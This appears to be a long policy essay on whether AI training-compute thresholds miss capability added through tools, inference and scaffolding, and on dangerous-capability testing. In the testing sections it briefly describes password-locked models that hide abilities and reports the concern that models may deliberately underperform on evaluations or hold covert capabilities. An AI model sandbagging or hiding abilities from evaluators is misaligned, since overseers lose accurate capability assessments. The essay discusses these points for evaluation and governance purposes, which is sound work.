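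David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the draft's threshold. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he allowed that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said on 30 November that the leading models now use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed figure. He argued that the rules would therefore impose costs on smaller firms and independent developers that rich laboratories could absorb more easily.

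The financial test in Anthropic's framework exempts small firms. A start-up that trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, earns $40 million a year and spends $200 million on AI research would exceed the compute threshold but neither of the financial ones, so it would have no duties. An independent developer would be even further from being covered.

This seems to answer Sacks's point about independent developers, but it is a weaker answer to his point about companies well behind the leaders. A software company with $600 million in AI revenue could pay for a 10^25 FLOP training run with about 1% of that revenue, even at 2024 prices. As computation gets cheaper, the compute threshold will exclude fewer companies of this size, and whether a company is covered will depend mostly on the financial test. Sacks's "eventually" is fair to that extent, though a company that large can presumably afford to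 test its models.

The exemption also weakens safety, because a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. A lower threshold is supposed to catch cases like a small company with a moderately large model and excellent tools, but that company would be exempt under the financial test. Lighter duties for small developers, as in California's law, would narrow this gap while still giving them some relief.

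Sacks's comparison with the leading models raises the separate question of where T should be. If danger begins at about 10^27 FLOP, a G of 10 gives a threshold of 10^26, and a threshold of 10^25 would require a G of 100, well above the published ranges. If danger begins at 10^26, a G of 10 is enough to justify a threshold of 10^25.

Better training methods are a reason to prefer the lower figure. If they have kept providing the equivalent of a doubling of training compute every nine months since mid-2024, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 performs like one trained with about 9 × 10^25 FLOP in mid-2024. Even without better tools, it would have been among the most capable models of 2024. So the gap between 10^25 and today's frontier doesn't by itself show that 10^25 is too low.

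### How many models a lower threshold would cover

A lower threshold gives developers more models to test and regulators more to supervise. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many released models would exceed various thresholds by the end of each year. They expected the world's total AI computation to grow about fourfold a year and assumed that 30–40% of it would go to training released models. They divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

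The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The counts are cumulative.

| Threshold (FLOP) | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

On these medians, lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would roughly triple the number of models covered at the end of 2026, from 24 to 77, and double the number at the end of 2028, from 81 to 165. A threshold left at 10^26 would cover about as many models at the end of 2028 as a threshold of 10^25 would at the end of 2026. As training compute grows, regulators will therefore have to handle more models or narrow their rules, whether or not they add a buffer for tools.

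These figures aren't forecasts of how many models any particular law will cover. For example, Kumar and Manning include models released only in China and leave out companies that modify somebody else's model. Their medians are also probably too low, because they relied on a database of notable models. They count models rather than developers, so their figures can't be used to estimate how much a financial test like Anthropic's would reduce the load.

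The forecast has held up reasonably well so far, but it hasn't been tested rigorously. Its 90% intervals contain all the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, which is weak evidence because data from those years helped set the forecast's assumptions. It predicts 23 models above 10^25 by the end of 2024, and the actual count was 24, although Kumar and Manning had fixed the size of that year's largest model at its estimated value.

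By April 2025 the count had reached about 30, with 2 above 10^26. At the recent rate of six new models in three and a half months, the total would reach about 45 by the end of the year, which matches the median. Sacks's figure of roughly 10^27 for the leading models also fits the forecast of about two models above that level by the end of 2026. A full count for that date would be a much better test.

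Kumar and Manning also considered thresholds that move with the largest training run. In their median forecast, a rule covering every new model within a factor of 10 of the largest run to date would capture 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend. Widening the margin to a factor of about 32, enough to cover the whole range of gains that Pistillo and colleagues give, raises this to only 20 to 24, so a generous buffer adds fairly few models.

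But a moving threshold rises as the largest training runs grow. A model that regulators would have examined in 2026 could fall outside the rule in 2028, when its tools would probably be better. A regulator that cares about a fixed level of danger would do better to keep a low threshold and impose only light duties on models just above it. Pistillo and colleagues describe proposals of this kind, including a 2024 US bill. It would have required only registration and benchmark tests for models with less training compute, but a safety plan and a permit for those with more.

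## The case that thresholds miss capability added at deployment

Critics of compute thresholds doubt that models below them will stay harmless, because what a model can do increasingly depends on what people add to it after training.

### Hooker's critique

Hooker (2024), then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made this case in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker calls current thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", mainly because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best daily scores among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to about 77% in two years. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

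These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they look, because they sort models by parameter count rather than training compute. Llama 3 8B took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, about the same as a 180-billion-parameter model trained on 670 billion tokens. The leaderboard also tested models without tools, so its scores don't measure what tools add. They do show that much smaller models can reach the same level of capability within two years.

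Hooker's argument about tools starts with a list of techniques that improve a model while adding little or no training compute, including instruction tuning, training on human preferences, step-by-step reasoning, longer context windows, retrieval and tool use. The EU and California do count the compute used for the first two, though it is usually small.

Hooker thinks retrieval matters particularly for biological and cyber risks, because both can depend on up-to-date knowledge. A long context window raises a similar concern. If a user can paste whole books or a sensitive biological dataset into a prompt, the model's training compute is a poor guide to what it can do with them.

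Hooker also argues that risk usually comes from a whole system rather than a single model. Many products pass a request through several models, and agents call tools and other agents. In 2024 no policy specified whether to count the compute of one model or of all the models in a system. The European Commission's later guidelines still count each model's compute separately.

As a remedy, Hooker proposes ranking each year's models on an index that combines compute with other measures, including benchmarks for the risks that worry governments. Regulators would then examine the top 5–10%. The index would account for tools only if somebody ran the benchmarks with tools attached. It would also require test results for many models every year, and one of the main reasons for a compute filter is to avoid that much testing.

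Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) condenses the essay for policymakers. It warns that more and more models far below a threshold may outperform models above it yet receive less oversight. Cohere develops language models, so it has a commercial interest in which models the rules cover.

### Reasoning, inference and scaffolds

Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind describe the problem in more detail in *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. One issue is that regulators may overlook the compute a developer uses before release for distillation, synthetic data and reward models. The other two concern reasoning training and tools.

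Reasoning training teaches a model to work through problems at length. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, while o1 scored 77% at its high-effort setting. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o and that the extra training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining (the long initial run on text). A law that counts later training would weigh this compute the same as pretraining compute, so the total would rise by less than a tenth. Part of the improvement came from letting o1 reason for longer about each question.

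Tools make training compute an even weaker guide to capability. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's o3 does significantly better with tools than without. It also cites Claude Code, Anthropic's software that gives a Claude model access to external tools and databases, making it a far more capable programmer. Epoch AI expects the difference between a model alone and a well-designed system to keep growing.

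A regulator could account for better pretraining methods by periodically revising the threshold. Epoch AI doubts that this would be enough for the newer sources of capability, because nobody understands well how much each contributes or how they interact. It still expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing in the models with the most compute behind them, and thinks compute could help identify which models deserve scrutiny.

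Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers what happens when people use far more compute to run a model. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like one trained with 10^27. The arithmetic comes from a rule of thumb in an earlier version, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*:

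effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

A factor of 10,000 is four orders of magnitude, so the model's effective level is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, or about 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

A user can save the extra compute for a few important problems, since running every request at 10,000 times the normal cost would be far too expensive. The concern is therefore greatest where a few good answers could do serious damage. Ord also suggests that OpenAI's deep research, which searches the web and writes reports, may well outperform a system pretrained with 10^26 FLOP, even though it is below that level itself.

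The main limit is that extra inference eventually stops helping. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) looked for this limit in public benchmark results. The work was part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has itself proposed strict compute thresholds. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens in total, while models trained with about 10^25 needed about 111,000. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that saving one order of magnitude of training compute takes 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, although those two token counts differ by a factor of 14, which is closer to 1.2 orders of magnitude.

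Both figures are close to the 1.4 implied by Ord's rule. The two analyses therefore roughly agree on the exchange rate between training and inference, but they disagree about how far inference can substitute for training. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores level off beyond a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute do better at every token budget. This makes it unlikely that a 10^24 model could match a 10^27 one by thinking for longer. But the number of tokens that models can use productively has generally been growing. The data is also sparse, leans towards science and other subjects with checkable answers, and doesn't cover repeated sampling, where a model makes many attempts and somebody keeps the best.

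It's also unclear how well this limit applies to models with tools. Most of the results come from exam-style questions, where a model gains little from writing more once it stops producing useful ideas. A search result or an error message gives the model new information, so a model with tools may keep improving past the point where one without them levels off.

Ord seems to have become less pessimistic about thresholds. The March 2025 version discussed "breaking" the strategy of governing AI through them, while the October report says that inference scaling will "complicate" it. It adds that regulators needn't abandon thresholds, partly because models trained with large amounts of compute also benefit from extra inference.

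In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compares the EU's threshold, the revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging code of practice, and finds all three "silent on inference". This is true of their numerical triggers, and also of those in California and New York. But it overstates the gap in EU law as a whole, because Annex XIII lists a model's tools among the designation criteria and, as Ord notes, the EU's Code of Practice requires developers of the most advanced models to take inference compute into account.

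Ansari also argues that when a model runs in a loop with tools and a persistent memory, the capability resides "in the scaffolding as much as the model". This claim is hard to test, because a scaffold can do very little without a model, and the same scaffold may help one model much more than another. Ansari concludes, more moderately, that training-compute thresholds are a useful and even necessary pre-screen but don't govern what happens to a model after training.

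Ord thinks that trying to fix the threshold by adding inference compute would turn it into a different kind of rule. Current thresholds identify dangerous models, but one that included inference would identify dangerous uses of a model, so the same model could be above the threshold for one task and below it for another. Pistillo and colleagues note in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* that developers rarely publish data on inference compute, which would make such a threshold harder to apply. Including inference compute would also do little to account for tools, because a single search that returns a crucial fact may add only a few thousand tokens to a run.

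### The argument step by step

The critics' case about tools comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. A compute threshold selects models by the number of operations used to train them.
2. Connecting a trained model to a tool adds no training operations.
3. Tools make some models substantially more capable.
4. Some models below the threshold become capable of contributing to serious harm once they have tools.
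5. Therefore, the threshold misses some models that matter.

The first two premises follow from how the laws define the compute count, so no experiment could refute them, although a legislature could change the definition. They apply only to the numerical threshold, not to the Commission's power to designate models.

The third premise is empirical, and hardly anyone disputes it. Even Heim and Koessler accept it. People disagree about how large the gains are and which models get them.

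The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise, which is also empirical. For the conclusion to hold, at least one model below the threshold must be fairly safe without tools and dangerous with them. Critics tend to defend a weaker claim, that the capability tools add can matter for serious harm. That could be true of the most advanced models while every model below the threshold remained harmless, in which case the threshold would miss nothing.

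Whether a threshold misses models that tools make dangerous depends partly on where it is set. If models become dangerous at 10^26 FLOP without tools and at 10^25 with them, the critics would be right about California's threshold of 10^26, which would miss every dangerous model between those two figures. They would be wrong about the EU's threshold of 10^25, which would miss none of them.

These critiques contain little direct evidence for the fourth premise. Hooker reasonably infers the point about retrieval from what retrieval does, but doesn't measure how much more harm anyone could do with it. The right comparison is with a person who has the same tools but no model, since anyone who can connect a model to a search engine can also use the search engine directly. The model adds danger only to the extent that it finds, combines or acts on information better than that person would.

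The case that thresholds miss capability added at deployment is probably stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. A model that can run code can try an attack, read the result and try again without a skilled operator. Much of the difficulty in making a biological weapon is in the laboratory work, where a search engine helps less.

### Two kinds of miss

The phrase "thresholds miss capability" covers two failures. In one, tools make a model below the threshold dangerous. In the other, a developer tests a model above the threshold without the tools it later receives.

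A developer could train a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold, and sell it in the EU with no duty to run a safety test. If a customer then connected the model to tools that made it dangerous, there might be no safety test on record, and the threshold would have failed.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, notifies the Commission in January, tests the model without tools and finds nothing alarming. In June a customer gives the model a code interpreter and network access, and it can carry out attacks that it failed at in January. The threshold correctly selected the model for scrutiny, but testing it without tools gave false reassurance.

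The two failures need different remedies. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would cover the first model but make no difference to the second. Better testing would help with the second model, but not with the first as long as nobody has to test it.

Critics don't always make clear which failure their examples illustrate. The models behind Epoch AI's examples, o3 and Claude Code, were probably already above the EU's threshold, so in the EU they would illustrate a testing problem at most. The same product can also be above one jurisdiction's threshold and below another's. If Ord is right that deep research was below 10^26 FLOP, it would be below California's threshold. It could well be covered under the EU's, which is ten times lower, and the question would then be whether OpenAI tested it with web search.

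Heim and Koessler recommend testing models periodically with enhancements, and retesting when an enhanced version amounts to a new model family. Both steps would reduce the testing problem, but somebody may add a better tool between tests. That is tolerable if tools improve gradually, as they expect, but less so if a single new tool makes a whole type of task possible. A developer also cannot test its model with a tool that a customer will build privately a year later.

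### When other checks make up for a miss

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's essay lacks nuance about what thresholds are for and doesn't accurately represent the laws that use them. They argue that most AI rules shouldn't depend on training compute at all. Rules on hiring or education can apply to any AI system used in those areas, copyright duties can apply to every general-purpose model, and negligence and criminal law apply regardless of a model's size. A first filter doesn't need to stop every dangerous model if one of these other checks will catch the ones it misses.

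This is a fair response to the charge that the EU relies on compute alone. But it works against the critics' argument about tools only if one of the other checks can catch a general-purpose model that is below the threshold and dangerous only with tools.

Ord observes that regulators could rely more on capability thresholds under the EU's AI Act, which lets the Commission designate models, but not under California's law. Courts could still hold somebody liable for the harm, and that prospect may make developers more careful. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, so it is a poor substitute for testing when the harm would be catastrophic.

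A second check can also miss the same capability as the first. Suppose ten models below the threshold are dangerous only when they have tools, and a regulator screens every model by its benchmark scores. If the testers ran the benchmarks without tools, the regulator will find none of the ten. The reference to tools in Annex XIII therefore has little effect unless the Commission's evidence includes tests with tools.

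Even a check that works may come too late. If a developer has published its model's parameters for anyone to download, the Commission can designate the model and impose duties on the developer, but it can't recall the copies. Ansari reviewed twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting AI models in use and found that fifteen rely on technology that major commercial providers already operate. Controls that depend on a provider are much less effective once people run a downloaded model on their own hardware, where they can also attach any tools they like.

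## The case for testing models with their full tool access

A developer or regulator can attach tools to a model and see what it does, instead of estimating how much training compute the tools are worth. Under this proposal, a developer's duties depend on what its model can do with full tool access, which means testing it with every tool that its users or misusers could plausibly give it. OpenAI already describes its most serious level of cyber risk in these terms. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, the company announced that its Astra model had reached that level, meaning that "with the right tools and access" the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

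The result of testing a model with its full tool access depends heavily on the testers. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the testers didn't bring that ability out. Much of the work is therefore elicitation, which means trying to get the best performance the model can give.

### How an assessment works

Guidelines from METR (2024), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, cover most of the steps in an assessment, such as testing whether a model could help people break into company networks.

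The testers first choose the harm and decide how much ability would be too much. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a checklist for developers, recommends setting a high-level threshold for each kind of danger and then expressing it as a test score. Here the threshold might be that an amateur using the model could get into an ordinary company's network, and the testers might decide that solving 60 of 100 realistic hacking tasks would show that the model had reached it. That number is a judgement on which experts could reasonably disagree.

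Next, the testers list the tools that a plausible attacker could attach. For hacking, these would include a command line, a web browser, a program that scans for known weaknesses, and published attack code. Most of these are free, so they belong on the list whether or not the developer's own product includes them. A robotic laboratory would belong on the list for chemical weapons only if the attackers could realistically get access to one.

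The testers then build a scaffold to connect the model to its tools. METR recommends the "best available scaffolding + tooling". At a minimum, the model should be able to reason step by step, use a command line and see the output, and keep track of tasks too long for its context window. The testers improve the scaffold on practice tasks and keep the final test tasks separate, because otherwise they might tune the scaffold to the test.

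During practice, testers look at why the model fails. If it refuses on ethical grounds, or a bug cuts off its instructions, the failure is weak evidence about its ability. METR advises fixing the problem and rerunning the task, or counting the task as solved. This is reasonable for refusals because a little fine-tuning usually removes them, and anyone who steals or downloads the model could do that. If the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept, testers should try to fix this on the practice tasks, but any failures it still causes in the final test count.

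Some fixes help on one task and hurt on another. For example, checking every step prevents mistakes on some tasks but may make the model run out of tokens on others. The testers can patch such cases one by one, or look for a general fix during practice and accept the remaining failures. They stop practising once they have fixed all the easy problems and dealt with every major cause of failure. If new causes keep appearing, dealing with the five most important is enough.

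The model also needs enough tokens, time and attempts. In an experiment with GPT-4, METR (2024) allowed 500,000 tokens per task, at least ten times what an efficient solution would need, and found that scores had stopped rising by then. If scores are still rising at the limit, raising it would probably produce a higher result. The number of attempts can matter just as much. A model that succeeds one time in ten has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts (1 − 0.9^20), and this figure is the more relevant one if the attacker loses little by failing.

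Finally, the testers run the same model on the same tasks with and without the tools. For some tasks, a run without tools is pointless, because a model that can't send commands can't break into a server, however much it knows about hacking. For those tasks, the testers could instead compare full tool access with access to only a command line, or have experts grade the model's written plans.

Suppose the model solves 20 of the 100 tasks with a bare command line and 50 with every tool on the list. The report should give both results. The higher score should determine the developer's duties, because a serious attacker would have the tools. The gap between the two scores helps show how much of the danger depends on the tools, and therefore how much the developer could reduce it by restricting them in its own product.

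METR also wants testers to read every final run that fell short of the best score and explain why it did. They should look for warning signs, such as much better results on practice tasks than on test tasks, or frequent failures on easy tasks. A good way to check the whole procedure is to try it on a "password-locked" model, one trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. The testers then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the evaluated model's performance dramatically, and ideally another team later tries to prove them wrong.

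METR acknowledged in 2024 that it hadn't yet carried out a full evaluation this way and called its recommendations informed guesses. Also, no test team can match the combined effort that thousands of users will put into a released model. Developers can partly make up for this by giving testers advantages that ordinary users lack, such as permission to fine-tune the model or access to a version without refusal training.

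### The safety buffer

Even a very good test only measures the model with today's tools. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend treating the result as a lower bound and adding a safety buffer. The buffer lowers the test result at which protections such as restricting release begin, so that they are in place before the model reaches the dangerous level. Heim and Koessler's buffer instead lowers the compute threshold that selects models for testing.

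The size of the buffer depends on how much tools and other enhancements are likely to improve before the next assessment. If the expected improvement is worth a factor of 5 in training compute, protections should start at the capability of a model trained with one-fifth of the compute that reaches the dangerous level. Let D be the training compute at which models reach that level with today's tools, and let g be the expected gain. Then:

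protections start at the capability of a model trained with D / g

If D is 10^26 FLOP and g is 5, this is 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

To use the buffer, testers have to convert it into a score. In the hacking example, the dangerous level is 60 out of 100. If scores rise by 20 points with every tenfold increase in training compute, a model with one-fifth of the compute scores about 14 points lower (20 × log10(5)). Protections should therefore start at a score of 46.

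The model that scored 50 is above this level. On the same assumptions, its developer used about 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train it. With the expected improvement in tools, it would perform like today's models trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and score about 64, which is in the dangerous range. A developer that knew only the score of 20 would probably have seen no reason to act.

A lenient pass mark can also serve as a buffer. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time and met the threshold if it passed half the tasks. A model that succeeded 10% of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest would have met the threshold with an average success rate of 5%.

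The main difficulty is estimating g. Eli and Joel tried to predict such gains in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, and warned that their work contained a lot of guesswork. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish when several enhancements help with the same task, so multiplying the separate gains would probably give too high a figure. The conversion into a score also assumes that performance rises smoothly with compute, which isn't always true. Too large a buffer would restrict models that would never have become dangerous. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a developer might need a smaller buffer if it monitors how customers use its model and can block risky enhancements.

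OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how a precautionary trigger can work without a numerical buffer. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level. By 18 August, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it was strengthening its monitoring and security, partly because of the preliminary evidence about Astra. It confirmed the finding on 1 September after further tests. If it had waited for confirmation, it would have lost more than three weeks.

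### What the EU requires

The AI Act requires companies to evaluate any model that presents systemic risk. They can meet that duty by following the EU's Code of Practice, which is voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they can also show that they comply by other means.

The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code, which independent experts drafted, requires companies that sign it to use "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Their testers must be at least as good at eliciting the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. The tests must also match how people are likely to use the model, for example through "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access".

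The testing requirement covers the systems that the developer plans to build around the model. It also covers systems that the developer knows people have built around similar models, unless it can rule out a similar use of its own model. A developer that doesn't intend to offer a web browser may therefore still have to test with one.

The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Companies must budget for long runs, repeat runs, and engineers who can find bugs and refusals that artificially lower the scores. Independent evaluators normally have to test the model too. The company must report how it elicited the model's abilities and how the scores compare across test settings. A company that tested with and without tools would therefore report both results, but the appendix on evaluations doesn't explicitly require a run without tools.

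The chapter's safety margin covers tools that nobody knows about yet. A company deciding whether a risk is acceptable must leave a margin for "capability improvements after the time of assessment" and for tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability. The chapter gives no figure for the margin, so two companies could choose very different margins and both claim to comply.

Signatories must also update their risk report if the model's capabilities or circumstances change materially, and one example given is "access to additional tools". If the company adds the tool itself, it must finish a full risk assessment before releasing the change. If somebody else adds it, the company has a reasonable time to respond after finding out. The company must normally update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, but not if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access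 to tools and other resources have stayed the same since the last report.

### What developers and public institutes have said

Company frameworks are mostly voluntary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets out which protections a model should have once it can do certain things, such as significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic promises a public risk report every three to six months, including the results of capability evaluations, and a separate analysis whenever it releases a significantly more capable model. But the sections on thresholds and risk reports don't specify which tools testers should give the model or how much effort they should put into elicitation. Anthropic says it can't yet give precise details of the tests that will show whether a model has passed a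 threshold.

Some of Anthropic's earlier promises were firmer. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry and can't commit to alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments a company won't follow.

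Anthropic covers the requirements of California's law in separate documents, so breaking a promise in its voluntary policy wouldn't necessarily break the law.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limitation that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. Testing with better tools won't reveal these capabilities if the model deliberately performs badly.

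OpenAI comes closer to a specific principle about elicitation. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the April 2025 version, which treats "any one-time capability elicitation" as a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI planned to run cheap, scalable tests often and more rigorous "deep dives" less often. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also lists long-range autonomy among the areas where the company is still developing its elicitation methods. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework again, so these promises may change.

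Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also links protections to levels of capability. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported about elicitation for their models, including Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with what the EU Code requires. The practices it records include flexible token limits in cyber tests and, in some weapons tests, five attempts at each task.

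Public institutes in the UK and US mostly offer advice and testing. The chairs who led the drafting of the EU chapter praised the UK AI Security Institute's technical staff but pointed out that it has no regulation to enforce. In 2024, the US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published draft guidance on misuse risk, which developers are not legally required to follow. METR suggested that the institute expand the guidance on elicitation.

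Developers sometimes do more than they have promised. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. But a company can generally end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

### Can testers foresee later tools?

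Testers can't try a tool that doesn't exist yet, and critics could argue that this makes the tests unreliable. How much this matters depends on how far a fixed model improves when someone later gives it a better scaffold or a larger budget.

In a 2024 experiment, METR assembled 195 tasks, including programming, server repair, web research and difficult science questions, and tested GPT-4 on them with a series of scaffolds. The simplest had only a command line and Python. A later version added tools for browsing, file editing, vision and structured reasoning. In the most elaborate version, the model proposed eight possible actions at each step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose the best one.

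The June 2023 release of GPT-4 solved 30% of the tasks with the simplest scaffold and 38% with the most elaborate one. Both figures have a margin of error of 6 percentage points, and METR found that the difference was not statistically significant. If the two results were independent, the 95% interval for the gain would run from just below zero to about 16 points. So the experiment is compatible with anything from almost no improvement to the model solving about 50% more tasks.

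OpenAI's own training had a much larger effect. Before OpenAI trained GPT-4 to follow instructions and act as an assistant, the model solved only 5% of the tasks with the simplest scaffold. METR spent a day or two on prompts for that version, so more effort would probably have narrowed the gap. Even so, the result suggests that testing a model before this training can badly underestimate its abilities. Once a developer has trained a model competently for this kind of work, dramatic gains from better software may be harder to find.

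Adding more scaffolding doesn't guarantee a better result. METR also tried two well-known open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, with the same model, and both did noticeably worse than its own simplest scaffold. An evaluator who used either agent instead would have underestimated the model.

Other retests showed larger gains. Davidson and colleagues report that replacing ReAct with LATS raised the score on a question-answering test from 32 to 71. LATS is the scaffold that multiplied running costs by about 80 on a coding test. METR says it left LATS out of its own comparison because LATS relies on the model being able to submit several answers and learn whether each one is right, which METR's tasks didn't allow.

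Larger budgets can have a similar effect when software can check the answers. Davidson and colleagues describe an experiment with AlphaCode, a programming system that generates many candidate programs, discards those that fail a few example tests, and submits up to ten of the rest. A 300-million-parameter version that generated a million candidates per problem did better than a version about 30 times its size that generated 1,000.

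This difference matters for choosing a safety buffer. Hackers often get immediate feedback, so the LATS and AlphaCode results may be a better guide to later gains in hacking than METR's. Somebody trying to make a biological weapon gets much slower feedback, so METR's smaller gain may be a better estimate for that risk.

None of these experiments is recent, and METR expected substantial room for improvement. It used only OpenAI's public fine-tuning service and didn't focus on dangerous tasks, which developers may have done less to optimise. Newer models can also work productively for much longer, so they may gain more from a good scaffold or a large budget. The evidence makes it reasonable to expect a careful test to catch most of what a moderately better scaffold could add in the next few months, but it is much weaker evidence about tools invented in two or three years.

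### Repeated testing and its limits

The usual reply is that developers can test their models again. If a developer hosts its model and reassesses it every six months, the buffer needs to cover only six months of improvement. If a new tool makes the model more dangerous than expected, the developer can restrict access, add safeguards or withdraw the model.

This doesn't work for open-weight models, because the developer can't recall downloaded copies. The buffer therefore has to cover the whole period in which people might use the model.

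Suppose tools improve by a factor of 1.5, measured in training compute, every six months. A hosted model needs a buffer of 1.5. If D is 10^26 FLOP, protections should start at the capability of a model trained with about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP. An open-weight model that people use for three years needs a buffer of 1.5^6, or about 11, so protections should start at about 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Diminishing returns could make that buffer too cautious, but the open-weight model would still need a considerably larger buffer than the hosted one.

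Restricting this model could still prevent harm in the meantime, even if newer open-weight models will have overtaken it within three years. If every developer used that prospect as a reason not to restrict its models, nobody would hold back the first dangerous one. The EU chapter has a related exemption, under which companies don't have to secure the weights of a model that is less capable than one already available for download.

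A more practical option in the EU chapter is to delay releasing the weights. The developer first offers the model through its own service, watches what customers build with it, and tests the most successful scaffolds. Waiting six months to publish the weights would replace some of the guesswork about tools with evidence, but it wouldn't account for tools that appear after the weights are downloaded.

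### Who decides which models to test

A full assessment is expensive, mostly because it requires skilled work. METR ran its smaller groups of tasks three times, so each scaffold needed 249 runs and at most about 125 million tokens. At a success rate of 38%, a team following METR's guidelines would then have to read and explain about 150 failed runs. It would have to repeat much of this work for biological weapons and every other kind of harm.

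The chairs of the EU chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to do this. They warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years and suggested that the Commission raise the threshold, explore thresholds based partly on capabilities, or make it easier for companies to contest the presumption of systemic risk. But choosing which models to test by their capability would require knowing that capability before testing them.

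A screening test could partly solve this. Developers would run a short set of benchmarks with a standard set of tools, and only models with high scores would need the full assessment. Similarly, the EU chapter already lets the companies it covers skip parts of the process for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. The new model must score no higher on light benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and the company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm.

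A regulator could adapt this for models below the compute threshold, but the adapted version should mention tools explicitly. The chapter's condition about known differences between the two models covers their capabilities, tendencies and safeguards, but not their access to tools. A company would have to consider a new tool under the more general condition about ways of causing harm, and might overlook the tool.

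Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must provide a risk analysis and whether it is good enough, while sparing smaller companies unnecessary work. This would prevent developers from exempting themselves, but the third party would still need a way to find the models to examine. Since developers know their training compute in advance, a low compute threshold could determine which models take the screening test, and their results with tools could determine which need the full assessment.

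A regulator would also need enough skilled people to check the results. Without them, it would have to rely on developers' claims that a low score reflects the model's limits rather than a poor scaffold. The chairs of the EU chapter recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and changing the recruitment rules so that it could compete for experts.

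## The case for regulating whoever adds the tools

Developers can't test a model with every tool that customers will add later, so some critics conclude that the law regulates the wrong thing. They see the trained model as only a component and think duties should fall on whoever builds it into a working system or runs that system.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that an agent's risks depend on its tools, its permissions and where it works. A company can grant an agent new permissions long after its risks were classified, and the AI Act may not impose heavier duties as a result. *Mind The Gap* (2026) also argues that legal definitions overlook the engineering decisions that matter most, such as which tools and data an agent can use.

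*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) found that changing only the scaffold changed how well a model complied with banking conduct rules, and that the effect varied between models. This is another reason not to judge a system by its model alone, although the evidence concerns rule-following rather than dangerous capability.

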